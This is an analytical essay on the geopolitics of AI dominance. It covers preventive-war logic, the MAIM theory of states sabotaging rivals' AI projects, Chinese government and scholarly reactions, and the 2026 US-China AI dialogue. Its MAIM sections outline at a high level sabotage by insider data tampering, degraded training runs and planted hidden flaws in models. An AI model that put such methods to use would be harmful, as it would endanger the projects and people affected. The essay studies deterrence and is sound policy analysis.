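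Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* rejects the assumption that democracies deserve the upper hand. It argues that autocracy is an internal characteristic and doesn't make a country a threat to others. It says the threat depends on whether a country is aggressive, and that the United States has a worse record of aggression than China. Its examples include the invasion of Vietnam, the wars after 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and the threats to take Greenland.

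The distinction is a good one, and Amodei does tend to slide from how China's government treats its own people to what it might do abroad. But Current Affairs goes too far in calling the threat from China baseless. Taiwan has real grounds for concern, as do countries whose ships China has driven off in the South China Sea. The objection also doesn't address one of Amodei's main reasons, his concern for the Chinese people themselves. Its more lasting point is about legitimacy. If much of the world sees the leading democracy as an aggressor, it will want to escape the coalition's predominance, however the members govern themselves at home.

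Democracies contain 26 per cent of the world's population, and the coalition would set terms for the other 74 per cent, which adds to the problem of legitimacy. Amodei could reasonably answer that most autocrats don't speak for their people either. That weakens the autocrats' claim to object, but their citizens would still have no vote in the coalition's decisions.

Making any order permanent also risks making its mistakes permanent. In the real 1991, black South Africans still couldn't vote in national elections. Women in the Swiss canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden voted on cantonal matters for the first time that April, after a court overruled the male voters who had refused them the vote. Gay sex was a crime in about half of American states. People then were as confident as people are now that they lived in advanced democracies.

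In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could make it technically possible to keep an institution pursuing the same goals for millions of years, because computers can store the goals exactly and copy the systems that enforce them. If they are right, the word "eternal" could be meant literally.

The best reply is that democracy is the form of government that lets people correct such mistakes, as voters and courts did in all three cases. Amodei wants democracies to improve and never proposes freezing their laws. But an "eternal 1991" would fix which countries have the upper hand, and the order could stay closed to other countries even if its members could still reform themselves. In June 2026 he proposed opening membership to any country willing to meet the standards, which would partly solve this. How much it would help depends largely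 on whether new members could change the standards or only accept them.

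## Why a declared bid for superiority invites sabotage

A government that refuses to yield could attack the coalition's AI projects before they succeed, and it has more reason to do so if it expects the coalition to dominate it afterwards. Amodei's essays are public, and they give Beijing grounds to expect that.

### Why a state that is falling behind might attack early

Political scientists call a war preventive when a state starts it because it expects to be weaker later. Such wars are puzzling because fighting harms both sides, so some peaceful deal should leave both better off. James Fearon argued in 1995 that states sometimes miss that deal because they can't bind themselves to keep it. A rising state may sincerely promise restraint, but once it is stronger it can demand more, and nobody can make it keep that promise. In 2006 Robert Powell showed that a large, rapid shift in power can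 lead to war in this way even when each side knows the other's strength and aims.

Suppose two equally strong states share something worth 100 a year for ten years. In a war, each would lose 50 and the winner would take everything, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 50 = 450 to each. An even split is worth 500 to each, so both should prefer it. But suppose the first state's chance of winning a war will rise to 90 per cent after one year. It could then get 0.9 × 900 − 50 = 760 by fighting, so it would leave the second state at most 140 of the remaining 900. Even if the first state gives up the whole 100 this year, the second can expect at most 240 from peace. The second state therefore does better to attack now and expect 450, even though both would get more from a lasting even split than from war now.

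Governments often have this motive and don't act on it. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union while it had the only atomic bombs. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, but President Johnson let China test a bomb. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A state that attacked American AI projects would face a far more dangerous opponent than Israel did.

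Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply the theory to AI. They ask what other governments would do if they thought the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that it could get its way on everything important and keep that position indefinitely. They think it is unclear whether AI could ever provide such an advantage. But a government that believed the United States was about to gain one, and feared for its own country's survival, might risk even nuclear war to prevent it.

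### When sabotage pays

The rival's choice can be put as a simple condition, which is only an illustration. Sabotage pays when

s × d × L > C

Here s is the chance that sabotage prevents the leader's dominance, and d is the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader will dominate it without sabotage. L is what the rival would lose if dominated, and C is its expected loss from retaliation. The table sets L at 100 and uses invented values for the rest.

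| Method | Chance of success (s) | Cost of retaliation (C) | Sabotage pays if d is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on a training run | 20% | 2 | 10% |
| Covert damage to buildings or power lines | 30% | 6 | 20% |
| Missile strikes on data centres | 60% | 60 | Never |

The perceived chance of dominance, d, is the chance that the leader will be able to dominate multiplied by the chance that it wants to. Suppose the rival's analysts put the first at 40 per cent and the second at 30 per cent. Then d is 12 per cent, and only the cyberattack is worthwhile. If the leader publicly declares that it wants superiority, the analysts might raise the second figure to 80 per cent, even though the leader has built no more chips. Then d is 32 per cent, and covert physical damage is worthwhile too.

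A declaration of hostile aims is usually more believable than a promise of restraint, because a state with such aims has reason to hide them. Amodei's essays are weaker evidence than an official doctrine would be, because he doesn't speak for the US government and was partly trying to persuade Washington, where toughness on China is popular. But foreign governments may not distinguish much between his views and official policy. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system built by Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power.

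Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote his sentence about turning a temporary lead into a durable advantage as evidence that AI companies plan for an outcome governments can't ignore. They also argue that pursuing total dominance through AI can be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. If other countries agreed, an open bid for dominance would lower C as well as raise d.

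Amodei's offer, by contrast, would make L smaller, because a rival that expected medicines, growth and a secure place in the world would have less to lose from the coalition's victory. But his demands for political change would offset some of that reduction, particularly for a ruling party that expects to lose power.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known prediction of such sabotage comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which claims that rivals will sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance before it succeeds. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplied training data to AI companies, when the paper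 came out.

A rival would probably begin with espionage, to find out how far a project had got and where it was vulnerable. It could then sabotage the project covertly, for example by having an insider tamper with training data or by degrading a training run so that the finished model performed worse than expected. If that failed, it could openly attack the project's computers, cooling systems or power supply. Missile or drone strikes on data centres would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI.

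Hendrycks and colleagues therefore advise against what they call a monopoly strategy, in which one country races to build superintelligence and uses it to dominate the rest. They doubt that an American crash programme, like the one that built the atomic bomb, could stay hidden or safe. Its data centres would be easy to find, and protecting them from a superpower would take time and money away from the race.

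They also think such a project threatens other countries because the leader could use its superintelligence to dominate them, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Even a rival that fully trusted American intentions would have reason to interfere, because the United States could still lose control. This supports the view that the race itself invites sabotage, and makes it less likely that Amodei's declarations matter most.

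Hendrycks and Khoja want governments to avoid escalating quickly through these attacks. They want each side to say which projects it would attack, build data centres away from cities, and let the other side check what those centres are used for. They hope this would hold back the most dangerous projects for some years, until states could reach a verifiable agreement.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three claims and gives a probability for each. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

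- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence: about 70 per cent.
- If so, it will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months: about 60 per cent.
- If both are true, Washington will back down and not risk a world war: about 60 per cent.

Multiplying the probabilities gives about 25 per cent. They are one researcher's guesses, and lowering each by ten points would reduce the result to 15 per cent. The first two claims alone give 42 per cent, which is more relevant to the coalition because attacks could wreck its timetable even if it refused to back down.

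### Whether a rival could see the bid coming

A rival can't learn from the public declaration how close the coalition is to success. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments may watch the wrong things. Satellites can find large data centres, but a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm, as when DeepSeek's R1 surprised American officials in January 2025. Progress might also be too fast for spies to follow, or be spread across many laboratories. Spying itself could cause a crisis, because a state that steals secrets to check on a rival can also use them to catch up.

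False alarms are a serious danger when real bids for dominance are rare. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a country is making one. Its rival's spies raise the alarm 90 per cent of the time when it is, but also 10 per cent of the time when it isn't. The chance that an alarm is genuine is then

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%

Two alarms in three would be false. If the country had openly declared that it wanted dominance, the rival might start from a probability of 20 per cent instead of 5. It would then judge the same alarm 69 per cent likely to be genuine, even though its spies were no more accurate.

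Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would frighten governments even if nobody had thought of MAIM. This is a fair defense of their theory, but it doesn't help the entente strategy, because the coalition would be part of that race.

### How much time an attack would gain

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that sabotage would achieve much, since a company can rebuild a data centre or train its model somewhere else. The formula that turns a chip advantage into months supports them. If the leader's effective compute grows eightfold a year, losing half its chips costs it only four months. To delay it by six months, the rival would have to destroy

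1 − 1/√8 = 65%

of its chips, or 82 per cent if effective compute grows 32-fold a year. No country could do that secretly. In a commentary for RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, assessed MAIM soon after the paper appeared. According to Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, their objections included that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

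But even four months would matter when the American lead is only about four to seven months. The leader would still have more chips, so it would regain its lead after a single attack, and the rival would need to keep attacking.

China might do better to attack the supply of new chips, most of which come from Taiwan. Hendrycks and Khoja say powerful states could block the supply chain for months or years. Suppose a leader's effective compute grows 3.3-fold a year from new chips and 2.5-fold from better algorithms. If new chips stopped arriving for a year, the leader would make only about five months' normal progress in that time, a delay of nearly seven months. China wouldn't have to strike American soil, but it would probably have to blockade or attack Taiwan, which could start the war that sabotage is supposed to avoid.

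A rival could also try to make the coalition doubt its own AI. Delaney suggests that China might plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The armed forces might then be afraid to use the model, which seems to make this a particularly good tactic against a strategy that seeks military superiority through AI.

Physical damage to data centres can last for months. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE and damaged a third in Bahrain. Two days later, AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) described the disruption as localised and limited. But one site in each country was still mostly offline by September, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times. Fire had damaged the buildings,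 and the water used to put it out had made the damage worse.

AI data centres are usually larger than the buildings Iran hit, which makes them easier targets. Each gigawatt of capacity costs at least $50 billion, so the 5-gigawatt complex planned in Abu Dhabi, within 200 miles of Iran, would cost at least $250 billion. OpenAI was supposed to be its first tenant but hadn't signed a lease by September. Emirati officials have discussed building underground and adding defences against drones. The coalition's offer to its partners includes data centres on their soil, which may put some of its most expensive equipment within easier reach of rivals.

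These attacks are weaker evidence about China and the United States, because Iran was already at war and fired cheap drones at nearby targets, while China would have to attack targets across the Pacific in peacetime.

### Public evidence of sabotage

The Amazon sites also ran ordinary cloud services, including banking apps, and were not AI projects. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it hosted American military work. The Guards gave no sign of wanting to slow American AI.

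Hendrycks and Khoja cite no case of a state sabotaging a rival's AI project, though they would have good reason to mention one if it were known. Their nearest example is the American campaign against Iran's nuclear programme. The lack of a cited case is only weak evidence that no state has tried, because governments rarely admit to covert operations and the best sabotage of a training run would look like an ordinary technical failure.

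A weaker rival may also prefer theft to sabotage. Copying a model brings it closer to the leader without destroying anything, and the leader may not notice. Delaney thinks China could decide it doesn't need sabotage if it can still steal American models late in the race. But this might change if the coalition secured its models and kept China short of the chips to run them. Both measures are central to the entente strategy, and if they succeeded, China would lose its main alternative to sabotage.

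### Where to draw the line

A threat of sabotage deters only if the leader knows what would provoke it. Wildeford and Delaney objected to MAIM, arguing that AI advances in small steps, so a rival may never find the moment to act. A nuclear attack during the Cold War would have been unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja later proposed a red line at fully autonomous AI research, where many AI systems design their successors without people.

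A Chinese official who saw how fast Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rose in 2026 would know that the red line was getting closer, but not whether to act when Claude led 50 per cent of the company's research or 90 per cent. The official would also depend on an American company to keep publishing the index.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), from a research institute that favours halting frontier AI development, questions whether the plan meets the conditions for deterrence. One objection is that the line might also come too late, because autonomous research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections suggest that process would take months to years. If it proved too fast, they would use inspections to enforce earlier red lines.

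They also argue that vague threats can work. The United States has suggested that it might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how bad the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested this by taking down its power grid. The example is encouraging, but attacking a power grid is a deliberate hostile act, while an AI company can cross a rival's red line by continuing the same work with fewer people involved.

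### Whether the threat deters or provokes

Rehman and colleagues make what is probably the best argument that the threat won't deter. A country that gives up its AI programme loses the programme, and a country that suffers sabotage also loses the programme, so it may as well try. Put in numbers, suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to the leader, that racing costs 10 and that stopping gives it nothing. If m is the chance that sabotage ruins the project, racing is worthwhile as long as

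100(1 − m) − 10 > 0

so the leader races unless sabotage is more than 90 per cent likely to work. But a leader that stopped might get something in return. If a deal in which both sides slowed down were worth 40 to it, racing would pay only while m was below 50 per cent. Delaney thinks such a deal would meet most American aims, since the country would stay powerful and avoid a world war. The threat therefore works much better with an agreement on offer.

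Hendrycks and Khoja's argument doesn't depend on the threat of sabotage stopping every project. They say a determined racer would still have to spend money on protection, and would reveal its intentions if it refused talks after repeated warnings. They think few governments would continue under those conditions.

Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side grows more paranoid and may start a war because it misreads the other. They also point out that a country able to finish superintelligence before an attack arrived could then block the attack. The leader would therefore want to speed up, and the follower would want to strike early. Even a cyberattack could escalate. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 American nuclear policy document that left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack.

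Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims about AI's effects on deterrence, including this one. Mazarr doubts the claim because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with new drugs and weapons still needing years of testing and production. There would then be no single moment when one country gained complete dominance or a rival had to attack. He adds that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think in these terms so far.

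If Mazarr is right, the danger of sabotage is much smaller, but so is the military advantage to be gained from a lead. Amodei's strategy depends on a lead of months becoming a large and lasting military advantage. If China believed that would happen, it would have a reason to attack. A defender of the strategy can't easily tell Washington that a brief lead will be decisive and expect Beijing to conclude that it won't be.

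### How the coalition could protect itself

Better security is the obvious defense against spies and hackers, and Altman put it first in his 2024 op-ed. But it takes time, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe present security at most AI labs as remarkably lax. Better security may also change how a rival attacks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a stable threat of sabotage requires projects secure enough to keep out terrorists but open enough for states to see and disrupt them. If the coalition shut out foreign governments completely, a frightened rival would know less about its projects and have fewer options short of bombing them. Delaney lists weaker cybersecurity as a sensible policy for anyone who wants mutual sabotage to stay limited. Amodei's supporters would be unlikely to accept this, because China could use the same weaknesses to steal models.

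Dispersal protects against missiles as well. The coalition could spread its training over many sites, bury some of them and keep spare equipment, as Mazarr recommends. Frelinger and Mueller likewise want an AI industry that can survive disruption. But neither plan is a bid for dominance. Mazarr would combine protection with a formal promise not to attack China's AI, and his goal is to keep the United States from falling decisively behind. A coalition that declared its intention to dominate while building these protections would give its rivals more reason to strike before the protections were finished.

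The coalition could instead try to move too fast for anyone to stop it, but its present lead is small. If autonomous research takes months or years to produce a decisive advantage, China will probably have time to respond, and if it takes only days, people will have very little time to check what the AI is doing.

Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher course, in which the United States promises massive retaliation, hardens its data centres and hides its progress. They call it risky but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear rules. They also point out that accepting MAIM would mean giving up the chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. That may be reason enough to take the risk for someone who shares Amodei's hopes. Retaliation raises C in the condition. It works best against missile strikes, whose origin is clear, and less well against a fault in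 a training run that might be an accident.

Reassurance would reduce the motive for an attack. Patell and Guest suggest several ways for Washington to show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. It could make public promises, change who can authorise the use of AI, or write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern a model's behaviour. Delaney describes a strong version of the last option, in which the AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a successor without the same limit.

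Such promises face the problem Fearon described. A country with overwhelming power could gain so much by breaking its word that a damaged reputation would hardly matter, and its leaders and their aims could change. American voters also might not punish a president for deceiving China. Patell and Guest still think restraint could work, because rivals are unsure whether dominance is possible and whether America would abuse it. Washington doesn't have to convince them completely. In the earlier example, cutting the perceived chance of hostile intent from 80 to 40 per cent lowers d from 32 to 16 per cent. At that level, physical sabotage isn't worth the risk, though cyberattacks still are.

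But Amodei would have to give up part of his strategy to offer credible reassurance. An AI that refused to help overthrow foreign governments might also refuse some of the intelligence work he wants democracies to do inside autocracies.

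## How the Chinese government and Chinese scholars have responded

The Chinese government rejected the central aim of the entente strategy almost three years before Amodei described it. In December 2021 it submitted a position paper on military AI to a UN arms-control conference, urging countries, especially major powers, to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". Beijing still takes that position, but it has also prepared for the United States to ignore it.

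### Official positions

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its chip controls. In it, the Chinese government opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI, and objects to unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. It wants every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its social system, and opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. So a year before "Machines of Loving Grace", the government had objected to a coalition of democracies, chip controls and foreign efforts to get around its censors.

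In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably based in Shanghai, and the government published an action plan that promised developing countries help with infrastructure, training and open-source models. Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) reports that a journalist at a Foreign Ministry briefing in September 2026 described China's AI cooperation organisation as recently founded. The action plan attaches no political conditions to the help it promises, which makes it easier to accept than Amodei's offer, but Beijing may expect something in return from governments that come to depend on Chinese technology.

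These principles suit China, which is behind in chips. China gives up little under a rule against seeking superiority as long as the United States is ahead, and a rule against interference protects the Communist Party's censorship. China also restricts exports of minerals that other countries need, which is hard to reconcile with its complaints about disrupted supply chains.

At home, Xi has talked more about self-reliance than about equal access. In April 2025 he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that China must face up to its gaps in AI and master advanced chips and basic software. He urged a national effort to build AI hardware and software that China controls. He also said AI work should be "application-oriented" and called for systems to monitor AI's risks and respond to emergencies.

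When Washington restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips in November 2026, two Chinese ministries responded the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of economic coercion and of suppressing Chinese high-tech industries (NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*). He also objected to "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's term for applying American law to dealings between China and other countries (etnet's *【ＡＩ】美擬限制中國遠程使用先進AI芯片，中國外交部斥長臂管轄*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). Both ministries objected mainly on grounds of trade and sovereignty, and neither mentioned the military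 balance.

On 3 December Qiu Wenxing, a senior diplomat at the Chinese embassy in Washington, gave a speech that bears more directly on Amodei's plan. He repeated China's four red lines: Taiwan, democracy and human rights, China's path and political system, and its right to development (UDN's *美國會就職前 陸駐美公使：將與兩黨議員接觸 說明「為何要友好相處」*). Chip controls touch on the right to development. Amodei's demand that coalition members reject AI-powered repression touches on democracy and human rights, and his hope of weakening autocracies from the inside touches on China's political system. Qiu also said that both countries understand they can't defeat each other and must learn to coexist. If his superiors believe that, they are far from accepting the "eternal 1991" that Amodei hopes for.

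### Minerals, chips and money

China's most effective countermeasure has been its control of minerals. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, which manufacturers need for the magnets in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines.

| Date | What Beijing did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, a day after new American chip controls | Beijing suspended the ban for about a year in November 2025 |
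| April 2025 | Required licences for seven rare earths and for magnets, after Trump raised tariffs | Foreign manufacturers ran short, and Washington agreed in July to license Nvidia's H20 |
| October 2025 | Extended the licences to foreign goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, with case-by-case review for advanced chips and military AI | Trump and Xi met in Busan. Beijing suspended the new rules, and Washington suspended a rule against subsidiaries of blacklisted firms |

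This is compellence, with China making the threat. It worked at least partly, since the American commerce secretary linked renewed chip sales to mineral shipments. Beijing's demand was limited, Washington could meet it quickly, and Beijing could lift the pressure. Amodei's demand that rivals give up competing has none of these features.

The threat to cut off rare earths has limits, because every cut-off gives other countries a reason to open their own mines and refineries. An economist quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* thinks Beijing would also lose the trade truce if it reimposed the rare-earth controls. By early December the Commerce Ministry had placed export controls on some legged robots with both civilian and military uses, but this may have been unrelated to the chip rule.

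Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying the chips that Washington was willing to let them have. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security flaws in the H20. The suspicion had some basis, because some American politicians wanted to require chips to report their location, but Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. In September, according to the *Financial Times*, the regulator told large technology companies to stop testing and ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. The same policy led to H200s piling up in Hong Kong a year later.

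A government can consistently denounce chip controls and turn chips away if it wants both the right to buy foreign chips and a protected market for its own chipmakers. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, attributes the "paucity of orders" for H200s to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind (TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

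The state pays for much of that effort. In May 2024 it set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two funds combined. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that some local governments had cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. The chip fund covers the whole industry over many years, while American companies expected to spend more than six times as much on AI infrastructure in 2025 alone.

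China's open-weight models are less clearly a response to the United States. The government encourages them, and they help countries that don't want to depend on Washington. But in a 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, called open source more a cultural than a commercial choice, and said it earns a company respect and helps it attract talented people. A company that publishes its models for those reasons may stop when it needs the revenue.

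### Replies to Amodei and Anthropic

The best-known direct reply to Amodei's position came from Yao Shunyu, a Chinese physicist who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind. In a blog post in October 2025, he attributed about 40 per cent of his decision to leave to Anthropic's anti-China statements, particularly an announcement that called China an adversarial nation. He added that he believed most people at Anthropic would disagree with that description.

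That September, Anthropic had extended its ban on selling Claude in China to companies anywhere that were more than half owned by Chinese firms. It argued that such companies can be legally required to share data or cooperate with Chinese intelligence services. Within a day, Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, offered Claude's customers help switching to its own model, with some free use and a price about a seventh of Claude's.

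Yao's departure and Zhipu's offer show how a hard line on China can help Chinese competitors by driving away researchers and customers. Neither shows that the effect is large, because Yao went to another American company and Claude's Chinese customers were a small part of Anthropic's business.

### Scholars on American containment

Most Chinese experts who write about this rivalry discuss American policy in general and are not responding to Amodei's essays. Yan Xuetong of Tsinghua University, one of China's best-known international relations scholars, published "Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age" in 2020, four years before the first of those essays. He already considered the world bipolar and expected an "uneasy peace", in which the two powers compete over digital technology but avoid direct war. Amodei, by contrast, treats bipolarity as a danger that chip controls can still prevent.

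Other scholars want to keep cooperation on safety separate from the rivalry. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua, argued in the *South China Morning Post* in February 2025 that work on AI safety has to rise above geopolitics. Her colleague Sun Chenghao suggested in May 2026 that discussing sensitive issues such as chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere of AI talks (TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*).

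Some Chinese scientists are as worried about AI as their Western colleagues. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carries a risk of human extinction. In March 2024 he and several other prominent Chinese scientists met Western researchers in Beijing and agreed on red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval. They don't speak for the government, so their signatures are only weak evidence of what Beijing would accept.

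Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the November 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi their friendliest of the year, but told Bloomberg, whose report The Straits Times carried, that it "will not alter the fundamental choices the US has made". Wu Xinbo of Fudan University was more hopeful about relations between the two governments, but asked only that officials on both sides carry out what the presidents had already agreed (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

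### Military writers

Chinese military writers share Amodei's belief that AI could transform war. In 2016 Chen Hanghui, of an army command college in Nanjing, discussed a coming battlefield "singularity", when combat becomes too fast for human minds to follow. The American analyst Elsa Kania made the idea known in English with *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). The People's Liberation Army still wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act before an opponent does, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

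But many of these writers doubt that their own side is ready. For CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick read 59 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI and found concerns about too little good military data, weak networks and sensors, inadequate testing, and systems that commanders couldn't trust. The articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, so they may understate what the army can do today. They still matter to the entente strategy because an army that already thinks it is behind is more likely to believe a coalition's claim to superiority. It also has more reason to prepare another way to fight back.

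### Whether Beijing is racing

The entente strategy assumes that China is trying to build powerful AI as fast as it can. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that the US and China would race "by default". The claim was already in dispute. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China had called for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied in the post "China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race".

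The government's main AI policy, the AI Plus plan, promotes use of the technology and sets no deadline for AGI. The State Council published the plan in August 2025. It calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030, and for officials to bring AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation.

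The H200 chips in Hong Kong are probably the best evidence that China is not racing to build powerful AI. A government that believed such AI was a year or two away, and that a lead of months could decide who ruled the world, would surely take every advanced chip it could get. Beijing left the H200s waiting, so it evidently valued its own chip industry above a small gain in frontier AI.

Some Chinese companies, however, say they are pursuing AGI or superintelligence. Liang said in a 2024 interview that DeepSeek's goal was AGI and that its problem had been the embargo on advanced chips, never money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. Such statements help to attract investors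 and staff, but they are also backed by actual spending.

The Politburo called for attention to the development of AGI in April 2023, and the national plan of 2017 aims for China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The state also protects its AI industry from foreign buyers, and in 2026 it blocked Meta's purchase of an AI agent product with Chinese founders. William Hannas and his colleagues at CSET have argued in several reports that American analysts pay too much attention to large language models. They describe Chinese state-backed research into other routes to general AI, such as systems modelled on the brain and robots that learn from the physical world. If they are right, China could be racing towards AGI in a way that counts of Nvidia chips don't measure.

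The evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are racing and that the government mainly wants economic benefits and independence from American suppliers. A secret state project is possible, but a large one would need many chips, and the government has been rejecting them.

Much of the disagreement is about timing. In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei accepted that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but he called that "almost irrelevant" because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. Beijing's choices make sense if the contest will last for decades, but they are a serious mistake if Amodei is right about the dates. The government could still change course by allowing the chips to be imported.

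The strategy has problems if China isn't racing. The coalition would be telling China to "give up competing" when it mostly wants to use AI in its factories and hospitals, which no government would give up for a promise of medicines. A public bid for superiority might also convince Chinese leaders that they have to race. Amodei could answer that widespread use of AI in China is dangerous even without a race, since in January 2025 he feared that China would combine equally good AI with its huge industrial base. But that argument is about China's economic strength, and it would justify holding China back whether or not it was racing.

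### The dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The Americans raised misuse of the technology, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. Amodei told ChinaTalk that, as he understood it, the Chinese side had shown little interest in safety. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little else followed.

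Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said at the time that he wanted a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors". TAG24 mentions the alarm over Mythos, a model that Anthropic had held back because hackers could exploit it. In early June, *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* (2026) endorsed the talks. It appeared in People's Daily, the party newspaper, under Zhong Sheng, the name the paper uses for commentary on foreign affairs.

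The first session took place in September, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade negotiations, chaired it. Having the same people lead both makes it easier to trade a concession on safety for one on chips or tariffs, but also easier for a dispute over chips to stop the safety talks. Sun had recommended keeping the two separate.

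At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" but said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). When a journalist asked whether China was moving towards Washington's narrower focus on safety and warnings, he restated China's usual position.

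In October, experts at the Brookings Institution in Washington discussed how to make the dialogue practical, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). On 10 November, Bessent set out an agenda of testing advanced models before release, keeping humans in control and alerting each other to serious incidents. He didn't say whether the incident channel was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). Six days later, his department helped direct the new rule on rented chips.

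The Shenzhen summit went ahead despite the rule. Xi met Trump at the airport on 18 November and the next day called for the two countries to guard against AI's risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would check it. Both governments did put their 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons in writing, though it covered much less.

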